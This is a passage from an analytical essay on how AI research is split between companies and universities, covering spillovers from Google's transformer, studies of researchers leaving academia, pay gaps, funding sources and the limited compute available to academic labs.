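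These figures do not show that company research collapsed. The share in the first row fell because spending on development grew quickly, while spending on research barely grew between 1990 and 2010. In the second row, the number of large firms that published rose from 184 to 528 as the total number of large firms rose from 201 to 717. Papers per million dollars of R&D fell only from 0.46 in the early 1980s to 0.40 in the early 2010s. The decline was sharper among companies that had once done a lot of science.

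Arora and colleagues give several reasons why companies cut back on basic research. Discoveries spread faster. Xerox had years to patent improvements to its copying process before others took an interest, but when IBM scientists announced high-temperature superconductivity, university groups and Bell Labs made important further discoveries within weeks. Investors pressed companies to narrow their businesses, which left them with fewer uses for unexpected results. Antitrust enforcement relaxed, so a firm that wanted to grow could buy a start-up instead of building a laboratory. Companies could also get much more from universities and start-ups. In one survey, 49% of innovating American firms said their most important new product had come from outside the firm.

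Drug companies are the main exception, and their case supports the spillover account. Patents protect drugs better than most products, so rivals gain less from a published discovery. Life-science firms published about one paper per patent in the 1980s and three to five per patent in recent years. In computing and electronics, the ratio of papers to patents fell by more than half.

How much of the decline spillovers explain is less certain. Between 1985 and 2015, the rate at which patents cited company science rose by about 350% for close rivals' papers and 150% for a firm's own. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's estimates imply that a 1% rise in rivals' citations cuts a firm's papers by 0.146%, and that a 1% rise in its own citations adds 0.083%. They multiply these rates by the full increases and conclude that the change could explain up to 40% of the fall in company publications. But rates like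 these apply to small changes, and they have to be compounded over large ones:

$$4.5^{-0.146} \times 2.5^{0.083} \approx 0.87$$

That is a fall of about 13%, while papers fell by about 60% relative to sales. By this estimate, spillovers explain closer to a fifth of the decline, and the other causes matter more than the headline figure suggests.

### Google and the transformer

AI companies were hiring scientists while older firms were letting them go. Google's publication of the transformer in 2017 is the best-known test of whether this hiring made business sense. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in 2018, and ChatGPT, released in 2022, became a serious competitor to Google's search engine. Google patented the transformer, but rivals still built on it. By 2023 all eight authors had left the company, several to start their own. Arrow had noted in 1962 that information spreads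 when staff change jobs.

Google also gained enormously from the transformer, so its rivals' gains don't show that it should have kept the research secret. It built its language model BERT on the transformer, put BERT into search, and later based its Gemini models on the transformer. Some of what rivals gained has also come back to Google. Anthropic depends on the transformer as much as OpenAI does, and Google supplies Anthropic with computing power under contract and owns part of the company. In the spillover account, a competitor's success is simply a loss, but Google also benefits when Anthropic succeeds.

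Nobody can work out the net result, because nobody knows what would have happened if Google had kept the design secret. Another group might well have found something similar within a year or two. Google also had less reason to hurry. By Arrow's reasoning, a company that already earns a great deal from search gains less than a newcomer from a product that might replace search.

A company can publish its research freely if hardly anyone else has the means to use it, and Google's scale was supposed to give it that protection. In 2019, Arora and colleagues argued that neither universities nor start-ups could match Google's AI research. Google had more than 1,700 AI researchers, its own chips, and a collection of 300 million labelled images, when one of the largest public collections had about a million. Large technology firms wrote 12% of the papers at five leading AI conferences from 2011 to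 2018, but 32% of those cited in patents.

Suppose researchers find a way to cut computing costs by 5%. That is worth $500 million a year to a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute, but only $5 million to a start-up that spends $100 million, so letting the start-up read about it does little harm. A competitor that also spends $10 billion would save $500 million too, and could use it to lower prices. Scale therefore doesn't protect a company from the few competitors large enough to threaten it, and by 2023 OpenAI was training larger models than Google.

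In this theory, laboratories in close competition can therefore either do less research that rivals could use or tell them less about it. In the earlier example, publishing left the firm with a gain of 5. Suppose that secrecy cuts the loss to rivals from 50 to 15, since departing staff still take some knowledge with them, and ends the hiring benefit of 25. The firm now gains 15, so secrecy is more profitable. Publishing would be more profitable only if the hiring benefit exceeded 35. Whether AI companies have become more secretive is a separate question, but the answer affects how to read the older evidence. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer measure research by counting papers, so a firm that kept its scientists but stopped publishing would look like one that had closed its laboratory. Their sample also includes only manufacturers and ends in 2015, two years before the transformer was introduced.

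Competition can also lead companies to do more research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer's model makes no clear prediction for cases where each firm responds to a rival's progress by investing more. This kind of racing is easy to see in AI, where a company that falls behind may lose its customers and staff within months. The spending it encourages will probably go mostly to work that will pay off before the next AI model is released.

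The spillover account also explains why a laboratory can close even when its results are good: the firm gains from the research only if it uses it. Meta's reorganisation, which put FAIR beside the product teams, looks like an attempt to use more of its own research. Langford's complaint about Microsoft resembles the story of PARC. If his group's version of the transformer was as useful as he thought, Microsoft paid the full cost of the research and got very little of the benefit, while a competitor who read the paper could have had most of it.

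## What happens when researchers leave universities

Companies get most of their AI scientists from universities, often straight after a doctorate and sometimes in mid-career. Whether these moves help or harm science depends partly on what the researchers publish afterwards. That used to be hard to measure because most studies rely on publication databases, where someone who leaves a university and stops writing papers no longer appears. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by tracking people's jobs as well as their papers.

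### Finding 42,000 researchers in the Census

Akcigit and colleagues matched authors in Microsoft Academic Graph, a large catalogue of publications, to US Census Bureau job records that cover over 95% of private-sector employment. The catalogue gives an author's name and institution but no date of birth, so a common name could belong to dozens of people. The economists therefore listed everyone with that name within 50 miles of the institution, found the institution in the Census register of employers, and kept the candidate who had a job there within two years of the paper. This identified 63% of author entries and at least one author on 81% of papers. The economists could then follow the pay, employers, papers and patents of about 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021.

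Industry's share of AI researchers rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, while its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%. The broad definition of an AI researcher helps to explain why the share of researchers grew so much more than the share of papers. In these figures, an AI researcher is anyone who has published mostly in AI or a neighbouring field such as computer vision or data science, and industry is every employer except colleges and universities, including hospitals. A student who co-wrote one vision paper in 2008 and has written software for a bank ever since still counts as an AI researcher in industry.

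In data matched by Akcigit and colleagues, the number of AI researchers at universities grew from about 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry grew from 3,500 to 22,500. The share of university researchers who left each year rose by about half during the 2010s, to 3.4%. Among those under 40 it reached 6.6% in 2021, compared with 1.1% among older colleagues. Doctoral students with paid teaching or research posts count as university employees, so many of these departures are presumably graduates taking a first job rather than professors resigning. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later, so a fair number came back.

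After 2017, more young researchers went to incumbent firms, defined as those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of such moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues link the change to the transformer, a design that favored companies with plenty of data and compute. That explanation is plausible, but Google, founded in 1998, turned 20 in 2018, so some of the increase may come from its hires being counted under incumbents instead of other firms.

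The departures also affect who does the research. Women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in universities but only from 19% to 23% in industry. Immigrants accounted for much of the growth in industry's AI workforce, and by the 2010s only 45% of that workforce had been born in the United States.

### The pay gap

The Census records give the first direct measure of what industry pays AI researchers. In 2015 dollars, annual earnings from a researcher's main job were:

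| Position in the pay ranking | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Universities, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 |

Each figure is roughly the pay needed to enter the group, not the group's average. The gap at the top 1% grew by some 400%, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, while the same gap for scientists in all fields grew by 75%. The industry figures are probably too low because they leave out unexercised share options and any later gains on shares.

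Pay for the top 10% matters more to a typical good department, since few professors could ever earn $1.9 million. In the top 10%, university pay hardly changed in 20 years, while industry pay more than doubled. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% in real terms, but Akcigit and colleagues think much of the fall comes from counting more doctoral students and part-time teachers. The fall in the average is therefore poor evidence that any particular professor's pay fell.

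Three years after leaving universities, AI researchers earned 63% more than they would have if their pay had followed that of colleagues who moved to another university. The premium for scientists in general was 23%. Part of the premium may compensate researchers for giving up the freedom to publish, which the biologists in Stern's study valued at about a quarter of their pay.

### What leavers publish

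To estimate how a move affects output, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities between 2004 and 2018 with people who moved from one university to another. Both groups had shown that they were willing to change jobs, which makes them more alike than leavers and people who never move. The economists compared researchers of the same age and field in the same year. They required four years of university work before a departure and four years outside afterwards, and they ignored the year just before the move, when job-hunting can distort someone's work. For papers, the method estimates a ratio of two ratios:

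$$\frac{\text{leavers' papers after} \,/\, \text{leavers' papers before}}{\text{university movers' papers after} \,/\, \text{university movers' papers before}} = e^{-1.04} \approx 0.35$$

Three years after the move, researchers who left universities wrote about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison predicts. Their yearly number of patents was $e^{1.84}$, or 6.3, times the predicted number, an increase of 530%.

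The percentage changes in papers and patents start from very different levels. Leavers had averaged 2.09 papers and 0.06 patents a year. If university movers' output had stayed level, a typical leaver would have gone from two papers a year to three every four years, and from one patent every 17 years to one every two and a half. That is a loss of about four papers for each extra patent. The patent estimate is very imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anything from about 120% to 1,700%. The estimated fall in papers is much more precise, at between 57% and 71%.

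The method assumes that leavers' output would otherwise have changed in the same proportion as university movers' output. The two groups had followed similar paths before the move, which supports the assumption. But university movers had been publishing more, at 3.39 papers a year, and a move between universities is often a promotion that brings students and grants. If such moves raise output, the estimate overstates the fall compared with staying put. The Census also records researchers' employers but not their jobs, so some leavers may have given up research.

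### Six companies and the tenure track

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used online professional profiles instead of government records to follow about 150,000 people worldwide who had published at any of 89 leading computer science conferences. The profiles don't list pay and contain only what people choose to enter, but they show job titles. The economists focused particularly on six large firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) and on tenure-track posts, the university jobs that can become permanent.

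| Job three years after the doctorate | Doctorate in 2005 | Doctorate in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Any job in industry | 39% | 53% |
| One of the six firms | 5% | 11% |
| Any university job | 61% | 47% |
| Tenure-track post | 26% | 15% |

These figures cover all of computer science. The better-known share of almost 70% in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, covers only doctorates in AI; *Towards Industrial Convergence* repeats it from Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. The move towards the six firms was, if anything, slightly stronger among graduates of the 50 best departments. Each additional AI paper before the doctorate was associated with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of starting at one of the six, while papers in other areas of computer science were associated with a higher chance of a university job.

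That pattern could mean that companies look for people with AI papers, or that people who want company jobs write AI papers. To separate the two, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes the referees' reports on rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Their method had four steps:

1. They took people who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and were not working for one of the six firms the year before. ICLR accepted 5,826 of them and rejected 11,963.
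2. They estimated each author's chance of acceptance, $p$, from the lowest and the most common of the referees' scores, the number of co-authors, and the author's age, sex, education, earlier papers and earlier jobs.
3. They gave each rejected author a weight of $p/(1-p)$. Someone with a 75% chance who was unlucky counts three times, and someone with a 10% chance counts about a ninth of one person. They chose the estimates so that the weighted rejected group matched the accepted group exactly, on average, in everything listed in step 2.
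4. They compared how the share working for the six firms changed in the two groups.

The comparison measures the effect of acceptance only if the two groups would otherwise have had similar careers. It also requires that ICLR sometimes rejects every kind of author, because otherwise some accepted authors would have no rejected counterparts. The weighting left out each paper's average score, which still differed between the groups. It was 6.16 in the weighted rejected group and 6.54 in the accepted group, so the accepted papers were probably a little better. But chance plays a large part in these decisions. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had papers judged twice in 2014, the second set of judges rejected about 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

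Acceptance at ICLR raised the probability of joining one of the six firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years, and it came almost entirely from men. Women with accepted papers became about 7 points more likely to have a tenure-track post, with no lasting change in their chance of joining the firms. So companies recruit on the strength of published work, in effect using a public peer-review system, staffed largely by universities, to choose which young university researchers to hire.

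### The missing papers

Miserocchi and colleagues compared the research of people who went to one of the six firms with that of people who took tenure-track jobs, over the five years before and after the move. The table gives the change in papers at the 89 conferences five years after the move, relative to the tenure-track group.

| Area | Papers a year before joining a firm | Change after five years |
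|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 0.50 | −57% |
| AI | 0.21 | −46% |
| Infrastructure, such as chips, databases and networks | 0.12 | −56% |
| Software, robotics and related fields | 0.10 | −77% |
| Security, privacy and society | 0.04 | −87% |

The paper counts are far below the Census study's because these conferences are selective. But the two studies used different records, countries and comparison groups, and both found a fall of around 60%, which is good reason to believe the figure. Recruits to the six firms had published more than the future professors, particularly in AI, whereas the leavers in Akcigit and colleagues' study had published less than the university movers. This is probably because the six firms choose prolific researchers, while leavers in general go to all kinds of employer.

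The 57% estimate is less reliable than the ICLR results because these researchers were not randomly assigned to companies. The future recruits' output was rising steeply before they moved. The estimate is too large if they were publishing more to get hired and would have slowed down anyway, and too small if their output would have kept rising. Part of the gap also comes from the tenure-track group, whose output dipped after the move and then grew.

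Miserocchi and colleagues calculate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are missing because researchers chose top firms over universities, along with 1,978 papers in other areas. Both totals are what one would get if roughly 10,700 people each had the same reduction in publications that the average recruit has after five years. The calculation treats each of them as a professor lost to universities. But universities have a limited number of tenure-track posts, and a researcher who had taken one would usually have kept out somebody else, who would also have written papers. The 1,050 is therefore a fair estimate of what these people stopped publishing, but the loss to public science is surely smaller, because it is the difference between their output and that of the people who got the posts.

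### Whether the later work is better or worse

After researchers joined one of the six firms, their chance of publishing anything that others cited within three years fell by about 11 percentage points, from 26%. Their chance of producing an AI paper in the top tenth by citations rose by about half, but that is only about four extra people in every thousand each year. In other areas of computer science, their chance of producing a highly cited paper fell by about a quarter.

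*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) counted moves between universities and companies. Miserocchi and colleagues summarise its finding on quality as a temporary rise in citations. A follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry.

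These results are compatible, since a researcher's average paper may attract less notice while her best one attracts more. Some decline is also to be expected whatever the employer. The follow-up paper found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions are the most likely to move, and people whom companies hire just after an unusual success will tend to do less remarkable work later. That explains a fall in novelty less well, and the fall is consistent with Liang and colleagues' finding that company teams write more conventional papers.

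### Lost work and redirected work

Akcigit and colleagues interpret their results as a move from open science to proprietary innovation, in which researchers work as hard as before but put their effort into patents, products and internal reports. The growth in patents supports this interpretation, and so does the higher pay, since companies would be unlikely to pay 63% more for researchers whose work wasn't useful to them.

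Miserocchi and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in papers. Companies may replace public research with similar work that they keep private, or they may direct people to areas where they have an advantage. Papers on language processing fell less than those in computer vision and core AI, and the economists suggest that this is because large language models need compute and data that universities lack. Recruits seem to have kept publishing in areas where their company can do work that nobody else can. The economists call this speculation. Neither study had access to the companies' internal research, so it is unknown how much unpublished work replaced the missing papers.

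Other people can still lose out when researchers shift their work from papers to patents. A patent discloses how an invention works but restricts who may use it, and for basic research, one extra patent does not make up for four fewer papers.

The evidence for redirection is stronger in AI than in the rest of computer science. The six firms' AI recruits published fewer papers overall but a larger number of highly cited ones, so outsiders still gained something. In those other fields, recruits published fewer papers and fewer highly cited ones. A database theorist who joins Amazon to work on its cloud may do excellent research, but the public sees much less of it.

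### Students who lose their professors

These estimates don't include the people left behind. Michael Gofman of the University of Rochester and Zhao Jin of the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business studied them by comparing the start-ups that graduates founded after more or fewer of their university's AI professors had left. They traced alumni on LinkedIn and checked professors' affiliations against publication records. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a workshop report, cites an early version of their work, which found that 221 AI professors at North American universities took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018.

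After AI professors left a university, its later graduates founded fewer and weaker AI start-ups, and those start-ups raised less early money. Doctoral students were the most affected, according to the AI Index (2021). Gofman and Jin interpret the effect as causal and conclude that graduates carry AI knowledge from professors into new companies. That interpretation holds only if the professors were not leaving universities already in decline, and the evidence covers only 363 AI entrepreneurs and 177 start-ups.

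Founding a start-up is also very different from doing basic research, and a student might found fewer companies because her professor had found her a good job at Google. Still, the pattern among doctoral students is what one would expect if they had lost close supervision, which matters at least as much for science as for business. Counts of a departing researcher's own papers leave out this loss to students, so they understate the harm that one senior departure can do. They probably overstate the harm when a new graduate leaves, since she has no students yet.

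### Departures since 2021

The pay data end in 2021 and the career data in 2023, but the estimates of output cover only earlier moves, because measuring a change in output takes several years of data after a move. Akcigit and colleagues used moves up to 2018, and Miserocchi and colleagues' five-year windows imply the same limit. Both studies therefore describe people who joined companies when Google Brain and FAIR published freely. If companies now publish less of their work, the fall in published output for someone who moved in 2025 is probably larger than 60%. The six firms do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia, so the 11% for 2020 graduates would understate leading AI companies' share today.

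Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns individuals. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, mention a reported offer by Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. That is over 20 times the pay needed to enter industry's top 1% in 2021, even after adjusting for inflation. The researcher had co-founded a start-up, so the offer is better evidence about competition between companies than about universities. Meta was also trying to catch up when it made the offer, and few professors will ever receive a similar one.

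Schneier and Sanders also cite Jurowetzki's 2025 paper, which found that the most cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The figure comes from a statistical model of nearly seven million papers and compares two extremes. Youth accounts for some of the difference, since in the Census data people under 40 leave about six times as often as older people. Still, the figure suggests that universities are losing the people they would most like to promote.

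They advise universities to stop competing for stars on pay and instead raise student stipends and postdoc salaries, limit the growth of top professors' pay, and offer intellectual freedom and credit for public service. This fits the evidence on age, because most departures happen long before researchers become stars. But a modest rise in stipends won't close a pay gap of over $300,000 at the top 10%, and intellectual freedom is less useful to researchers who can't get the compute they need.

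### Who is left to govern AI

When researchers leave universities, oversight of AI may suffer more than discovery. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warn that as professors and students leave, "society risks losing the expertise to govern what those labs build". Their own friends and colleagues have left Stanford and the University of Texas, among other places. They argue that understanding AI increasingly requires access to it, which concentrates expertise and power in what they call the "Silicon Tower". People at the companies use models months ahead of the public ones, and at OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour.

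Governments can consult people who work for companies, who often know more than any professor, but regulators then depend on experts whose employers have a stake in the answer. An engineer who thinks her company's tests are inadequate may be unable to say so in public, or may have more to lose by doing so than an academic with a permanent post. Akcigit and colleagues likewise value universities for replication, benchmarking and independent evaluation, and for long-term work on safety that commercial incentives may neglect.

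The best numerical support comes from Miserocchi and colleagues' table, in which security and related research fell by 87%, more than any other area. Security researchers find flaws in systems that companies would rather present as sound. The economists also worry about robotics and software engineering, where academics test machines and programs that hospitals and factories will use. However, the 87% is a fall from a small base, because the recruits had written only about one paper per person every 24 years on security and society, a category that also includes visualisation and computational biology. Averages also cannot show the effect of losing people like Dawn Song, the security specialist who went from Berkeley to Meta in 2026 and who matters more to the field than an average recruit would.

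A country also needs far fewer people to scrutinise AI than to build it. American universities have three times as many AI researchers as in 2000, so a shortage of competent critics isn't inevitable. Whether there are enough depends on how many of these researchers study the companies' systems and whether they can get access to them. People who return from industry could help with both because they know how the companies work, though confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say.

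## Who pays for university AI research and what it can afford

University AI researchers need money for salaries, students and compute. In the United States, most of their outside funding has long come from the federal government. Companies pay for a growing share of the country's basic research, but they spend nearly all of that money in their own laboratories.

### Who funds basic research

The federal government funded most US basic research every year from 1953 to 2012 and has funded less than half since then, according to the National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), an official account of American research. The table shows these shares in 2017 dollars.

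| Funder of US basic research, all fields | 2012 | 2023 | Change in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 52% ($41 billion) | 41% ($46 billion) | +12% |
| Business | 21% ($17 billion) | 35% ($40 billion) | +137% |
| All funders | $79 billion | $113 billion | +42% |

Federal funding rose slightly when adjusted for inflation, and its share fell only because business funding grew much faster. The figures cover every field, so they include drug companies' research as well as Google's.

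These funding shares are also partly estimates. NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) explains that surveys record how much federal money goes to basic research, but statisticians use a model to divide the rest among the other funders. NCSES therefore can't test these comparisons statistically. Its newer figures put the federal share of basic research funding at 40% and the business share at 34% in 2024. They don't show that the business share has peaked, because some companies changed how they report R&D in 2023.

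Little of the business money reaches universities. The National Science Board reports that businesses perform 99% of the R&D that they fund. Universities spent $108.8 billion on R&D in 2023. The federal government supplied 55% of that, the universities themselves 25%, and businesses between 5% and 6%. In 1979 the federal government had supplied 67% and businesses 3.6%, according to Coughter, who writes for the innovation-policy group SSTI. Universities have mostly had to make up for the fall in the federal share from other sources, including their own funds.

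Computer science depends on federal funding more than most subjects do. Federal agencies paid for 67% of university R&D in computer and information sciences in 2023, and the Defense Department was one of the two largest federal funders. Companies showed no sign of taking over by the 2024 financial year, when federal funding of university R&D grew by 8.4% and business funding by 2.1%, according to Instrument Business Outlook's *New Report Details Higher Education Science R&D Spending*.

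### Comparing AI budgets

In a 2023 *Science* article, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report a much larger gap. US agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while industry spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide that year, which suggests that companies outspent these agencies by more than 200 to one.

One of the two sums is one country's research budget, excluding its defence agencies, while the other is almost identical to estimates of the whole AI market by the research firm IDC. IDC (2022) put sales of AI software in 2021 at more than $340 billion, while SiliconANGLE (2021) reported an IDC forecast of $341.8 billion for AI software, hardware and services together. If a bank buys a $1 million program to detect fraud, the purchase adds $1 million to a market total like this but may fund no research. The R&D spending of the five largest technology firms would be a poor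 substitute, since it also covers phones and delivery systems.

A better comparison is with AI R&D by American businesses, which the National Science Board puts at $37 billion in 2022, about 25 times the agencies' $1.5 billion. But most business R&D is development. Of the $697 billion of R&D that businesses performed in all fields that year, $43.4 billion, or about 6%, was basic research. If the share was the same in AI, companies did about $2.3 billion of basic AI research.

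| What companies spent | Amount | Multiple of the agencies' $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI market, 2021 | $340 billion | 227 |
| US business AI R&D, 2022 | $37 billion | 25 |
| Basic research within that, if AI is typical | $2.3 billion | 1.5 |

The last row is a rough guess and may well be too low, because AI companies do more science than most companies. It also overstates the government's spending on basic research, since some of the agencies' $1.5 billion went to applied work. Still, the size of the gap depends heavily on what one counts. The $37 billion is the more useful figure for judging who can build and test the largest systems, but the gap in basic research alone is far smaller.

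The $37 billion is uncertain because more than half of it comes from filling in or reweighting answers to make up for companies that did not reply. NCSES has since estimated business AI R&D at $65 billion in 2023, so the gap has probably widened, though part of the increase could be due to error in the earlier estimate.

Ahmed, Thompson and Wahed made a fairer comparison in their later Brookings article. In 2019 Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on DeepMind, as much as all the non-defence agencies allocated to AI in 2021. DeepMind was mainly a research laboratory at the time, so the two figures are nearly comparable, and the comparison still favours the companies.

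### Whom the papers thank

Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used these acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They took the names from Scopus, a large publication database, and checked every name that appeared at least ten times by hand. Software matched the rarer names against the resulting list of companies.

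Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public and nonprofit bodies funded 51% of the papers, companies funded 10%, and the other 39% named no funder. Among papers that named a funder, about five in six named a public or nonprofit one.

Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies increasingly release their work on their own websites or as preprints, which the conference data would miss. The decline after 2020 may therefore not mean that companies lost interest.

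| Funder named | Papers | Median citations | Average citations | Papers with "high impact" | Average age of cited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 12% | 4.79 years |
| Public or nonprofit body | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4% | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 2% | 5.03 years |

The median is the best guide to the gap in citations. The median company-funded paper received about twice as many as the median publicly funded one. The "high impact" column exaggerates the difference because it favours small groups of papers, and company-funded papers are the smallest group. Its percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, where the h-index is the largest number $h$ such that $h$ papers have at least $h$ citations each. If a group became five times larger with the same mix of good and bad papers, its h-index would rise by much less than five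 times, so its percentage would fall.

Gnewuch and Ruas also found a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so funding explains less than 2% of the variation in citations ($0.133^2 \approx 0.018$), not the 13.3% they report. Company-funded papers tend to be cited more, but the funding predicts very little about any one paper. Part of the correlation is probably due to companies choosing groups that were already well known.

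The paper's full title claims that company-funded work is also more insular and more biased towards recent research, but the evidence for insularity is thin. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than the average paper did, but publicly funded papers and papers with no funder each cited their own group by an even larger margin. Company-funded papers did draw on a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77% of their references going to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for the rest.

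Company-funded papers showed a slight bias toward recent work. On average, they cited work about seven weeks newer than the work cited by publicly funded papers, and less than three months newer than the work cited by papers with no funder. It would be hard to show that a gap this small matters for science.

The study's main strength is that it measures funding directly, whereas most counts rely on where authors work. But Scopus lacked the large NeurIPS conference, so Gnewuch and Ruas replaced it. They also counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit as industry, which includes many firms outside Big Tech. Company employees have little reason to acknowledge their employer as a funder, so many papers written inside companies are probably counted as having no funder. Acknowledgements may also leave out help such as free computing time.

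### What four GPUs can do

Money matters in AI partly because it buys compute. Suppose a company team uses 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, which is modest by the standards of the leading laboratories. That comes to

$$1{,}000 \times 24 \times 30 = 720{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

A researcher with four GPUs of the same type, running day and night, would need

$$\frac{720{,}000}{4 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 20.5 \text{ years}$$

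For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in several countries. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and a better-equipped one could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer and no cluster. Respondents with a cluster complained of queues, sometimes two or three days long.

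Some 85% of respondents had no budget for renting computers from cloud companies, but buying can be cheaper. A machine with eight A100s, a type of GPU common in data centres, cost less than $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. At that rental price, about $1.85 per GPU-hour, the company team's 720,000 GPU-hours would cost a university around $1.3 million. The percentages are rough because the survey was small and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people through social media and academic chat groups. People with too little compute may also have been more likely to answer.

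Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long such equipment would take to train several published models. They timed a few training steps for each, tried different ways of saving memory, and extrapolated to a full run. The table gives their estimates, in days, for Pythia, a family of open language models.

| Parameters in the model | Four RTX 3090s (desktop GPUs) | Four A100s | Eight H100s (a newer type) |
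|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 32 |

The billion-parameter model would have taken 41 days to train on four A100s with ordinary settings, and careful engineering more than halved that time. Its original developers trained it in three days on 64 GPUs.

A billion parameters is enough for some serious basic research. Langford's group at Microsoft, for example, tested its variant of the transformer on models of that size. A university group with four A100s could train one in under three weeks, but an experiment on architecture needs many runs to compare designs and to check that a gain isn't due to chance. Twenty runs would take about a year. A single run at 6.9 billion parameters takes nearly six months, too long for most doctoral projects.

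Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what the field loses. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, in 2021, researchers credited much of its success to its training objective, the rule that scores the model's answers during training. Controlled experiments later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Universities are a natural place for such experiments, but the work requires training several models that differ in only one respect. Only 17% of the respondents said they trained even small models of under a billion parameters from scratch in this way. Most adapted or ran existing models.

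### Compute in published papers

Published work uses about as much compute as academics have. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied papers on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. They searched 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found 5,889 about foundation models. These made up 2% of accepted papers in 2022 and 35% in 2024. They added about 600 papers that had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. A small language model extracted details from the texts, and 229 first authors answered questions about 312 of the papers.

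The main results were:

- Senior authors at universities accounted for 4,851 papers and those at companies for 1,425. Google and Microsoft each published more than any university.
- The median paper used four GPUs. The average was 46, because a few projects used enormous numbers.
- Papers on pre-training, the initial training of a model on a mass of general data, used significantly more GPUs than others. They made up only 13% of the total. Nearly half the papers studied how trained models behave in use, and 36% adapted existing models.
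- The open-weight Llama models from Meta were the ones that researchers used most.
- Projects took a median of about four months.

Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations. The link was stronger when they measured the chips' combined speed instead, which makes sense because one new GPU can do the work of several old ones. Papers rejected at ICLR had used somewhat less compute on average than accepted ones, but the two groups overlapped so much that compute was a poor guide to which papers were accepted. They conclude that more GPUs do not by themselves lead to more influential research.

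That conclusion is fair for the papers studied, but it is weak evidence about research that was never done. If academics choose questions they can answer with four GPUs, the median paper will use four GPUs, and papers that use more will not look much better. The small share of papers on pre-training fits this explanation, but it would also be small if most interesting questions were about models that already exist.

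The compute figures are also incomplete, because only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs its authors used. Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the author's own answer for 140 papers. The author had used more GPUs than reported in 46% of these papers and fewer in 15%. Authors said they had used some of the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the paper. The true median is therefore probably above four GPUs.

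Funding was even harder to trace, because five papers in six didn't name a type of funder. Of the roughly 1,000 that did, 85% had government money and 29% had company money, with some overlap. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, only about one funded paper in six had company money. Foundation models may attract more company funding than the rest of AI, but the evidence is weak because so few papers named their funders.

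### Public compute

Governments can buy machines that no single university department could afford. In 2023, a US federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That would have been about $430 million a year, less than a third of what Google spent on DeepMind in 2019.

The programme so far is a much smaller pilot, which began in January 2024 with computing time from federal agencies and companies. Nvidia promised $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, mostly in computing, so the public programme has relied partly on company gifts. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. American universities had about 12,000 AI researchers around 2020, and the pilot also served scientists in other fields, so most of those AI researchers have probably never used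 it. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US agency for non-medical basic research, awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. That money pays for an organisation, and the NSF has not yet decided how much compute the centre will be able to distribute.

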